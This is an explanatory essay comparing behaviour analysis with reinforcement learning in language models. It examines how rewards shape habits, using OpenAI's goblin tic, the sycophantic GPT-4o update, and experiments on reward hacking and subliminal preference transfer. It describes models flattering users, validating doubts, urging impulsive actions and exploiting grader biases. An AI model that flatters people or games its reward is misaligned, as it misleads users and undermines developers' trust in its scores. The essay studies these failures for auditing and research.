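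His first example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as going into the shop or taking out a wallet. Because those thoughts were about pizza, money and friends, strengthening them makes the person more likely to go out for pizza. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and with enough repetition the person might come to care about reward itself. Turner considered this a possible path to seeking reward, but saw no reason to expect it by default.

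Turner's second example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. He suggested calling the button's effect a "cognition-updater" instead of a reward, since "reward" suggests something pleasant that anyone would want. If the robot learns that pressing the button changes its weights, it still has no evident reason to press it. Doing so would make the robot more inclined to press buttons, but the training has strengthened its behavior toward trash, not an interest in being updated.

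Some theorems that seem to prove the opposite guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner replied that this guarantee depends on conditions real agents don't meet, such as trying every action often enough. He pointed out that if such a theorem applied to us, we would all eventually travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. People avoid this partly by never trying the drug, and an algorithm can't strengthen an action that the agent never takes.

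Turner's argument closely resembles Skinner's refusal to say that the pigeon had learned it would get food by stretching its neck. Both infer only that the behavior became more frequent. But Turner also describes what goes on inside the agent, which Skinner preferred to leave out.

A serious objection is that training could favor a policy that aims at a high score. Graders make mistakes, and when their scores don't match the quality of the answers, a policy that works out what the grader will score highly gets more reward than one that simply does the task. If such a policy arises, continued training should favor it. Turner's argument shows that training on reward is not enough to make reward a model's aim, but it leaves open how often models acquire that aim anyway. He later specified that he meant policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a learned model of the environment.

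Sam Ringer made the related but blunter argument that models don't receive reward at all. After the model acts, often over many steps, a separate program scores what it did and another changes its weights. The score is never an input to the model. Ringer compared training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. He concluded that we should think of reinforcement learning as selecting behavior rather than offering an incentive for it.

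The breeding comparison needs correcting, because a breeder waits for useful variants to turn up without knowing what in a dog's brain makes it sit, whereas the gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight. Training is more like examining one dog's brain while it sits and then adjusting the connections involved. The difference between models and animals is also less clear than Ringer suggests, since a dog's biscuit goes to its stomach and a signal set off by the biscuit changes its brain.

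The remaining difference is that the dog notices the biscuit. A rat sees, smells and eats the pellet, and can remember it when it next comes to the bar. A model trained in the standard way has no comparable record of its scores. But in some methods, the designers feed the reward to the model as an input. An agent playing a video game may have the score on its screen, and a model that runs the tests on its own code reads the results before it finishes. Ringer's claim is true of the update rule but not of every system trained with it.

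### Frozen weights

After release, developers stop applying the training rule, so the model is as likely to answer a given text with flattery the millionth time as the first. No reinforcer maintains the flattery, so it has no function in the clinical sense, and no process is running that could weaken it.

A functional analysis of a model's flattery would give a misleading answer. Suppose a researcher runs four sets of conversations with the model. When it flatters her, she thanks it in the first set, withdraws the task she gave it in the second, and ignores the flattery in the third. The fourth set is a control. Each conversation begins from the same weights, so the model's opening replies would be about equally flattering in all four sets, however many sessions she runs. A clinician who saw this pattern in a child would suspect automatic reinforcement, but the model's flattery persists because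 nothing is changing the weights, not because it reinforces itself.

A language model's behavior can still change within a single conversation through in-context learning, which *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* describes as using information in the prompt to do a new task without any change to the weights. If a user responds warmly to each of the model's compliments, the compliments and warm responses accumulate in the text the model continues, and the model may give more compliments. If reinforcement is defined by its effect, the user's warmth would then be a reinforcer, but the effect lasts only as long as that text remains part of the input. A functional analysis of later turns might detect this effect, but it would show what influences the model in conversation, which may differ from what graders rewarded in training.

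Even while training continues, withholding reward doesn't tend to eliminate a behavior in a model the way withholding food does in a pigeon. Suppose flattery in the small model has reached a probability of 0.21, and the developers change the grader so that it gives every reply the same score. If that score equals the baseline, θ doesn't change. If it is 1 below the baseline, a flattering reply lowers θ by 0.79, and a frank reply raises it by 0.21. Flattering replies occur 21 percent of the time and frank ones 79 percent, so the changes average out to zero, though flattery may still drift up or down by chance.

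To remove flattery, the developers have to score it lower than the alternative. This is less like extinction than like the treatment in which four autistic children got a better reinforcer for asking than for problem behavior. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. That penalty could pull flattery back toward its original rate, but it would do so whether or not flattery had ever earned a reward.

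Developers choose to freeze a model's weights, and other artificial systems keep learning. Johansson tested a reasoning program called OpenNARS for Applications on tasks from operant psychology. In one, he reversed which response was correct midway through, and the program adjusted. Johansson and Hammer (2026) explain in *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding* how systems of this kind track evidence. The program attaches two numbers to a belief such as "pressing this switch brings food". One is the share of past cases that supported the belief, and the other is a confidence of w / (w + 1), where w is the number of cases. After nine successes in ten tries, the share is 0.90 and the confidence is 0.91. If the switch then fails ten times in a row, the share falls to 0.45 and the confidence rises to 0.95. The belief behind the behavior weakens, without any baseline,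 because the reinforcer stopped coming.

This program represents outcomes and pursues them. The policy-gradient rule can strengthen a behavior in a model that has one weight and represents nothing about food or scores. An observer who saw only that both systems repeated rewarded behavior could not tell which one had a goal.

### Effects beyond the rewarded context

An animal carries reinforced behavior into new settings. A boy whose head banging has brought attention from his father may try it on an uncle. A model does something similar for a specific reason, which is that the same weights take part in all its replies. When the algorithm rewards action a in situation s, the log-probability of some other action a′ in another situation s′ changes by approximately

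α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a′ | s′)

The dot stands for multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the two actions depend on the weights in similar ways, the sum is positive and rewarding one makes the other more probable, while if they depend on the weights in opposite ways, the sum is negative and rewarding one makes the other less probable. The other action's probability stays the same only if the sum is zero.

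Suppose the small model now also receives business plans. One weight affects its flattery of both poems and plans, and each kind of request also has its own weight. The probability of flattery starts at 0.10 for both. The model then flatters one poem and scores 1 above the baseline. The probability of flattering a poem rises to 0.40, because the shared weight and the poem weight both changed. The probability of flattering a business plan rises to 0.21, because the shared weight changed, even though the training records would contain no score for any reply about a business plan.

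A large model shares its weights across situations in ways that nobody designed and that need not follow human ideas of similarity. A clinician can usually guess which people and places resemble those where a child's behavior was reinforced. Developers have less basis for such guesses, and they may find a behavior in situations very unlike any in which they rewarded it.

The rule also gives every part of a reply the same credit. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its fragments, so if a reply of 300 fragments scores 1 above the baseline, the algorithm multiplies the gradient of every fragment by 1. The update pushes up the probability of the compliment, but also of the greeting, the third comma and an unnecessary joke. Over many replies, the effects on accidental features tend to cancel, because these features appear in bad replies as often as in good ones.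 But a feature that happens to appear mostly in good replies is reinforced even if it had no effect on the score. Skinner's pigeons acquired their turning and hopping in much this way.

During training, an accidental behavior that always accompanies the intended one can be impossible to distinguish from it. Ringer discussed an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level from left to right to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. Every rewarded run in training had involved both going to the coin and going right, so the reward was equally consistent with either behavior.

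A behavior analyst would say the experimenters had reinforced a class of acts without finding out what defined the class. The usual remedy is to vary the situation during training so that only the intended behavior earns reward, but this works only for variations that someone has thought of.

### Behavior that no reward produced

Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining on text, before any grader scores its output. In pretraining, the algorithm changes the weights by α × ∇ log π(a | s), where a is the fragment that actually came next in the passage. This is the policy-gradient rule with R − b fixed at 1 and an action taken by a human writer instead of the model.

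Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula on the developers' example answers. If they train the small model on one example of a flattering answer, the probability of flattery rises from 0.10 to 0.21, as it does after one good score. No one could tell from the resulting weight which of the two had happened.

Reinforcement learning and training on examples differ when a behavior is rare. Suppose a model would flatter only once in a million replies. With reinforcement learning, it would produce a million replies, on average, before there was any flattery to reward. Training on examples with a step size of 1 brings the probability of flattery above one half after fifteen answers. Staddon's remark that reinforcement can work only on the behavior that variation produces therefore applies to models too, but developers can get around this by supplying examples of the behavior. A model trained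 on those examples flatters because the people who wrote them did, and it has no reinforcement history for flattery.

Errors can also come from pretraining. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, using a 2023 version of GPT-4 that has since been superseded. They gave it simple tasks with a single right answer, such as putting a reversed list of words back in order. It got 97 percent right when the answer was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was an unlikely one, though the task is equally mechanical in both cases. It also encoded and decoded common ciphers better than rare ones that were just as simple, and translated into the usual form of Pig Latin with 42 percent accuracy, against 23 percent for an unusual variant.

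Their explanation begins from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is how common the output is as a piece of text. This shouldn't matter when only one answer is correct, but it does if the model gives any weight to wrong answers. Suppose that, judged by the input alone, the correct sentence is nine times as likely as a near miss, but the near miss is twenty times as common in ordinary text. The near miss is then the more likely output, by 20 to 9.

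A clinician looking for the reinforcer that maintains these errors would find none, and no grader needs to have preferred them. McCoy and colleagues compare them to human back pain, which is partly caused by a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Natural selection helps explain the pain, but the pain serves no purpose.

McCoy and colleagues call their approach teleological because it starts from the goal that a system was trained to accomplish. That goal, next-word prediction, is what the training algorithm was adjusting the weights toward. It doesn't follow that the model represents accurate prediction as an outcome and works to bring it about. They analyzed only the prediction stage and left the effects of later tuning for future work, reasoning that prediction takes up most of training. This is a fair reason to start there, but it doesn't show that prediction explains a given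 habit in a model that has since had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected when B. F. Skinner wrote a book arguing that reinforcement explains how people learn and use language. *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959) accepts the term "reinforcement" in the laboratory, where an experimenter can point to the food pellet, but argues that it loses its meaning outside. Saying that pretraining reinforces a model too, perhaps by rewarding it for correct predictions, extends the term in a similar way.

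Skinner defined a reinforcer as something that strengthens behavior, so the law that reinforcers strengthen behavior is true by definition. According to Chomsky, the claim that people learn language *only* through reinforcement has no content unless we can say what counts as a reinforcer. Skinner's examples made this hard. In one, a child in a nursery is reinforced automatically by making sounds he has heard from others. In another, a writer is reinforced by readers who might live centuries later. If "reinforcement" is used this way, people can be reinforced by events that they never encounter, or that never happen. Chomsky concluded that the word had a "purely ritual function" and stood in for "wants", "likes" and "wishes".

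The first part of this objection is weak when applied to reward in reinforcement learning. The score is recorded before the weights change, so anyone can read it without looking at what the model does next. The claim that scores above the baseline made flattery more common can therefore turn out to be false for a particular training run.

The objection does apply to the suggestion that pretraining rewards correct prediction, if this is meant to make imitation a case of operant learning. In pretraining, the model has emitted no behavior, and no consequence has followed. Calling the update a reinforcement anyway would teach us nothing more about it, and we would lose the distinction between a behavior that a grader favored and one that the model picked up from text. Going from "graders rewarded flattery" to "the model wants approval" makes the same substitution that Chomsky complained of, but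 in the other direction.

He also argued that animals and people learn a great deal without reward. Rats that had explored a maze without food made far fewer errors than rats new to the maze once food was put in it. Some young birds learn characteristic features of their song before they can sing it. Children of immigrants can pick up a new language from other children in the street, while their parents may try much harder and never master it.

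Behavior analysts have often replied that Chomsky was attacking a behaviorism that Skinner didn't hold. Some of Chomsky's evidence bears on the theory that reinforcers work by reducing a drive such as hunger, which Chomsky acknowledged that Skinner rejected. The reply has some force, but a defender of Skinner still has to say what reinforced the rats while they explored, and to identify it by something other than their learning. Skinner never wrote an answer to Chomsky. In a lecture included in the extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he admitted that he had probably shirked a responsibility, and welcomed a colleague's reply in a behavior-analytic journal, *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (MacCorquodale, 1970).

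Relational frame theory is a later answer that doesn't rely on simple conditioning alone. As Johansson and Hammer describe it, the theory holds that people learn through reinforcement to respond to *relations* between things. A child rewarded for matching many pairs of equivalent things learns sameness in general. If she then learns that A is the same as B and B is the same as C, she can infer without further reward that A is the same as C. This is a better reply because it predicts which untrained responses should appear and after what training. But it still assumes that children typically acquire language through histories of this kind, which is the point in dispute.

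Practical results support a more modest claim, that reinforcement can build verbal behavior in young children with developmental delays. According to *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming*, Skinner's book on language prompted little basic research but was fundamental to methods for teaching these children to speak. Those results don't show that children who never needed such teaching learned to speak through reinforcement. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* grants that Skinner overstated his case but questions textbooks that treat Chomsky as the outright winner.

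Language models are a case that neither man had. A network that starts with random weights becomes fluent by predicting text, with no consequence following anything it does. This counts against the view that fluency requires reinforcement, and also against the view, which many readers have taken from Chomsky's work, that it requires a built-in grammar. But models learn from far more language than any child hears, so their success is weak evidence about how children learn to speak.

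## Can a model's behavior be traced to a reward?

Developers can trace a model's behavior to a reward by retraining the model without that reward and checking whether the behavior still develops. In a functional analysis, a therapist can move a child between conditions several times a day, but a released model's weights don't change, so its developers have to go back to an earlier version and repeat part of the training. This is expensive for a large model, so developers usually look for evidence in their training records first.

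### Functional analysis for a trained model

The developers first have to decide which outputs count as the behavior. Suppose users complain that a model keeps mentioning goblins. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that is only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. Counting the word "goblin" is therefore not enough, because the word is appropriate when a user asks about folklore. The developers need to compare the model's answers with text people wrote for similar purposes. They also need to include variants, because a search for "goblin" will understate the habit if the model does the same thing with trolls and raccoons.

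They then list everything in training that could have produced the behavior. The list can be long, since developers combine many reward signals. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer as some of the things it takes into account. The list should also include the examples that the model learned to imitate. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers sampled 10,000 ordinary requests, had a small model answer them under instructions to be a nerdy mentor and always include a goblin, and kept the answers that did. Asked for the time in Perth, the model brought up "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". The researchers used these answers to teach other models to mention goblins by supervised fine-tuning, without a grader.

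For each reward signal on the list, the developers can compare the scores of matched outputs with and without the behavior. The best match is two versions of the same answer that differ only in the suspected feature. *DynaCF* (2026) uses such pairs to find reward models that respond to surface features. Let R(x, y) be the score for answer y to request x. An answer y⁺ beats a competing answer y⁻ by the margin R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻). The researchers rewrite y⁺ to neutralize features such as its formatting or tone while keeping its content, and calculate the margin again. The competing answer's score cancels, so the change in the margin is

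Δ = | R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y_cf) |

where y_cf is the rewritten answer. The absolute value gives the size of the effect but not its direction. Developers who wanted to know whether a grader favored goblins would have to keep the sign.

Superficial features of an answer can affect the score a grader gives it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six such features that might raise a score, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

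A higher score for goblins would show only that training could have reinforced them. To find out whether it did, the developers remove the suspected signal, retrain, and then restore the signal to see if the habit returns. Everything else has to stay the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) is a good example. Its four training runs use the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware, and differ only in the reward. In one run, the reward is a random number, so any habit that appears there came from the training process and not from what the reward favored.

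*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) uses a stricter control from research on animal learning. Two copies of a model start from identical weights and receive the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depend on its own answers. The other copy is called the yoked control. Schulz was studying how well models learn later tasks, and in every pair the copy whose rewards depended on its answers learned a new task faster. The same design would suit a habit like the goblins, because it separates the effect of receiving rewards from the effect of being rewarded for particular answers.

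Developers have an advantage over clinicians because they can start several training runs from the same saved weights, while a clinician can't make two identical copies of a child and treat them differently. Developers still need to repeat each run with different random seeds, since training doesn't give exactly the same result twice.

The last step is to look for the behavior in contexts where no one rewarded it. This is hard to do thoroughly, because developers can't easily guess where a habit will spread. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested several ways of predicting which other traits would change when researchers trained a model toward one trait. For supervised fine-tuning, the best method assumed that a model would change as other models had after the same training, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the actual changes.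 Much of the change didn't depend on the trait. The changes produced by training toward no particular trait predicted the actual changes with a correlation of 0.58, so developers need a comparison run of this kind before they credit a change to a particular reward.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI did some of this tracing after its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It published its findings in April 2026 as *Where the goblins came from*.

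OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but OpenAI didn't find the level of use especially alarming at the time.

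The rise with GPT-5.4, a few months later, was bigger. This time OpenAI noticed that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of ChatGPT's optional styles. Choosing it added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to the start of the conversation. The prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to undercut pretension with playful language, and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response without it. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from an internet trend would have been spread more evenly.

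OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its models to follow the personality instructions, so it suspected that this training was making them mention goblins more often. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

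The reward used in the Nerdy training could explain the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not those elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present. So OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general style.

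OpenAI also described how a feedback loop could develop. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. If developers then use the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

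### How good is the evidence?

OpenAI made a reasonable case that the Nerdy reward helped to spread the goblins, but it didn't complete a functional analysis.

The concentration of goblins among Nerdy users is the weakest evidence about reward. A prompt that calls for playfulness and celebrates strangeness might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never received the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI acknowledged that the prompt partly explained the quirkiness. A simple check would be to give the same prompt to a model from before the Nerdy training and count how often it mentions goblins.

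The comparison of scores bears directly on the reward. Matching outputs by task rules out the possibility that goblins scored well only because they appeared in easier tasks. But an answer with a goblin in it was probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favored a playful style that tended to include creature words, rather than the words themselves. OpenAI could have narrowed this down by editing only the goblin out of an answer and scoring it again. The 76.2 percent is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

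The parallel rise fits OpenAI's explanation rather well. When two contexts share a weight, as poems and business plans did in the small model that flattered its users, a change in that weight multiplies the odds of the behavior by the same factor in both. So we would expect a nearly equal proportional rise if the Nerdy training mostly changed weights that the model uses everywhere. But another reward that favored whimsical metaphors, or fine-tuning examples with goblins in them, could also have changed those weights. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have needed a second training run that was identical except for the Nerdy reward, and it reported no such run.

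Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking became less common after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This removed a cue but left the weights unchanged, so it was not equivalent to the removal phase of an experiment, which withdraws the reinforcer. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at everyone else's rate, that alone would have reduced mentions by about two-thirds. Similarly, a boy may stop banging his head while the father who reinforced the behavior is away.

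GPT-5.5 is more informative because it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. So the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is less clear what established the habit in GPT-5.5, since OpenAI had started training the model before finding the cause, and both the reward and the goblin-filled examples could have contributed.

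OpenAI then removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Doing both was sensible if the aim was to get rid of goblins, but even if goblins had then disappeared, nobody could have told which change had worked. To find out, OpenAI would have needed four training runs, one with neither change, one with each change alone and one with both, and then a run with the reward restored. That would have been a lot of expensive training for a habit that most users found harmless. The case therefore supports a claim about what probably contributed to the habit, but OpenAI's phrase "root cause" is a little too strong.

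### Instructions against goblins and removal of the reward

When OpenAI employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed that it often mentioned goblins. Retraining would have taken too long, so the company added an instruction to the text that Codex gives the model before each task. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

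An instruction of this kind is an antecedent. It can work immediately, and developers don't have to know why the model has the habit. But it works only while it is in the model's context. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back. The list of animals could also cover only habits people had already noticed. If the training had also encouraged some other whimsical figure of speech, an instruction about animals wouldn't have prevented it.

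Removing the reward affects only later training, so it can prevent the habit in a model that hasn't acquired it yet but doesn't change a finished model. To remove the habit from a model that already has it, developers would have to penalize goblins or go back to weights from before the habit appeared.

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) tested how the timing of a penalty affects a shortcut in which a model trained to answer questions about videos relies less and less on the video. The researchers saved the weights before the shortcut appeared, while it was appearing and after it was well established, then continued training from each point with the same penalty for the same number of steps. The measure of the shortcut fell to 0.60 when the penalty started before the shortcut appeared, but only to between 0.74 and 0.78 when it started as the shortcut was appearing. The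 penalty lost much of its effect when it started after the shortcut was well established. Larger penalties reduced the shortcut more. If language models generally behave like this, a habit that a reward establishes in one month could take longer than a month to undo.

Filtering the data is only practical when developers can find the offending examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that interventions on data worked mainly when the behavior could be traced to specific samples. A text search can find mentions of goblins, but flattery is much harder to find because an agreeable answer need not contain any particular word.

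### The sycophantic GPT-4o

Flattery had already caused OpenAI a more serious problem a year earlier. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it said the update had combined several candidate improvements involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

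This could happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 1 point above. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user ratings a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.6 below the frank one overall. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, it scores 0.2 above. Training now makes flattery more common, even though each signal scores it the same as before.

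Experiments by Cheng and colleagues, described by Wu and colleagues, provide independent evidence that users reward validation. Across 2,405 participants, people preferred and trusted assistants that validated them, but the validation also made them less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair it. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings reflects the preference but not the harm to the user's relationships.

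OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Clinicians dispute whether to test reinforcers one at a time, and a similar question arises here, because separate tests could not have detected an interaction between the changes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change *may* have played a part. It didn't describe training runs with only some of the changes, so it didn't establish an interaction either.

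OpenAI had no test in its release process that tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. Without a count of sycophantic responses, nobody could have done a functional analysis at that point.

OpenAI used the same two kinds of remedy that it later used for goblins. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The rollback was a cleaner reversal than anything in the goblin case because it replaced the weights. It's good evidence that something in the update produced the sycophancy, but it doesn't show which part, because OpenAI removed all the changes at once.

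### Experiments that vary only the reward

Researchers have done in small models what OpenAI didn't do in either case. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias to a grader and kept the rest of the training the same. Their reward was

J_biased = J_unbiased + α × b

Here J_unbiased is the score a language model judge gives an answer against a written list of criteria. A second judge checks for a single feature and sets b to 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The bonus size, α, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers tried four features: particular words, a particular output format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer within the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each bonus on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions.

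The rewarded feature took over in six of the eight cases, and the judge's ordinary score then stalled or fell while the total reward kept rising. These are the six, with the training step at which the habit took hold:

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
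| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. Features with a ratio above 1 became established earlier, which makes sense because the ordinary reward was then reinforcing them too. Six runs are a small basis for a general law, but the pattern also held at α = 0.3 and α = 1.0.

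In the two failures, blessings never took over in the instruction tasks, and the special format never took over in the health tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model produced them too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them much, which is Staddon's point about variation again. Finding a bias in a grader therefore doesn't show that a model acquired the corresponding habit.

On a test of following instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bonus for self-praise, and 23.7 after training with it. The bonus therefore explains the decline much better than training in general does. Wang and colleagues didn't take the bonus away from a model that had already acquired a habit, so their study is better evidence of what establishes a habit than of what would remove it.

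*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) came closer to the removal step. Nautiyal trained a small model to answer prompts containing "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first with ten fine-tuning examples and then with a bonus during reinforcement learning. Nautiyal then retrained the model without the outputs that had received the bonus. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" was 35, 15 and 30 percentage points lower in three runs with different random seeds. Removing the same number of other outputs made no difference in any run.

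This is about as specific as a matched treatment in the clinic. In the first run, though, the habit still appeared in about 65 percent of the tests after the rewarded outputs were removed, because the ten examples were enough to establish it. Mentions of goblins could also persist after the Nerdy reward is removed if enough of them remain in the fine-tuning data. Nautiyal also found that identical settings in the main experiment produced the habit in 100, 40 and 70 percent of tests, depending on the seed. A company that trains one large model with a reward and the next without it could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the reward.

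A reward can teach a preference that no one could find by reading the outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model that the researchers had made prefer some animal, such as elephants, by instruction or fine-tuning. It scored each list by how likely it would be to write that list itself. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. After 80 updates, the trained model's preference had moved toward its judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid settings, compared with a copy whose judge preferred a different animal.

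They then split the reward into c, the part the two judges shared, and s, the part on which the judges differed, and trained on r = c + α × s. Removing only s eliminated the transfer. This is the clearest separation in any of these experiments, because the model was still rewarded for the same lists, without the part that depended on the animal. The effects were small: a typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 percent and often didn't change the model's answers. The transfer also did not appear in most settings. But a developer who searched those lists for elephants, as OpenAI searched its data for goblins, would have found nothing to explain the shift.

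### Who can do this

A complete analysis needs the reward signals, the outputs they scored, the fine-tuning data, the saved weights from each stage and enough computing power to retrain the model. For a commercial model, usually only the developer has all of these. Outsiders could see that ChatGPT talked about goblins, and users' reports helped start the investigation. But outsiders couldn't see that the Nerdy reward existed, let alone that it favored goblins. They also couldn't have calculated that Nerdy users got two-thirds of the goblin mentions, because that figure comes from ChatGPT's private traffic. The Decoder's article about the case relies on OpenAI's account, so it doesn't independently confirm the cause.

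People outside the company can still study cues. Anyone with Codex could alternate between running it with and without the instruction about creatures as often as they liked. This is a proper reversal experiment, but it tests the instruction, not the reward. The model can also change without notice. Wu and colleagues report that on September 25, 2026, Xiaomi replaced a model with a version that repeated itself less, and kept the same API name. A researcher who had measured the model's habits before and after that date would have been comparing two models.

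With an open model, outsiders can look for the source of a behavior without the developer's permission. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied OLMo 2, whose developers released its training data. The researchers compared the model before and after preference training, a stage in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. They found several habits that had emerged in that stage and ranked the training examples by how closely they matched the change inside the model. These findings don't show what OpenAI's graders rewarded.

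Even a developer may not be able to trace a behavior to a reward from records alone. Some methods try to identify which training outputs taught a behavior by looking at how each one changed the weights, and they would take much less computation than retraining. Nautiyal compared several of them with a crude control that ranked training steps only by the size of the change, regardless of the behavior. The control matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. The methods were mostly finding periods when the model had learned a lot. Nautiyal's training logs had also kept only coded fingerprints of the outputs, not their text, so part of the analysis had to use newly generated outputs.

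Independent auditors could do part of the work of tracing a behavior to a reward if developers gave them good records. Wang and colleagues built a detector from a language model and gave it the requests, answers, scoring criteria and total scores from training, but no information about which bias they had added. Over the six runs, its best version estimated when the habit began to within 20 steps on average. An auditor with similar records from OpenAI could have searched for a rise in mentions of goblins during training and checked which answers scored well. The auditor would still need OpenAI to train the model again to find out whether removing the Nerdy reward would have prevented the rise.

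## When do past consequences make a behavior "for" something?

Suppose OpenAI had retrained its model without the Nerdy reward and the goblins had disappeared. The company would then have known which reward established the habit, but it could still have asked whether the goblins were *for* anything. Philosophers have argued about such questions since the 1970s, mostly using hearts and wings as examples. Nobody designed the human heart, yet hearts seem to be for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, though they do both. One popular explanation is that we have hearts today because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood. If the same explanation applies to learned behavior, a reinforcement history could give a behavior a purpose even when the animal or model has no goal.

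### Wright's analysis

The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed the best-known early version in a 1973 article. Allen, Bekoff and Lauder, in *Nature's Purposes*, give his definition. The function of X is Z if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A rat's lever pressing fits this definition. The rat presses the lever because pressing delivers food, and the food arrives because the rat presses, so the function of the pressing is to get food. Flattery by a reward-trained model seems to fit too. The model flatters people because flattering replies scored above the baseline, and the replies got those scores because they were flattering. The definition doesn't depend on what the rat or the model is trying to do, and Wright analyzed goal-directed behavior separately.

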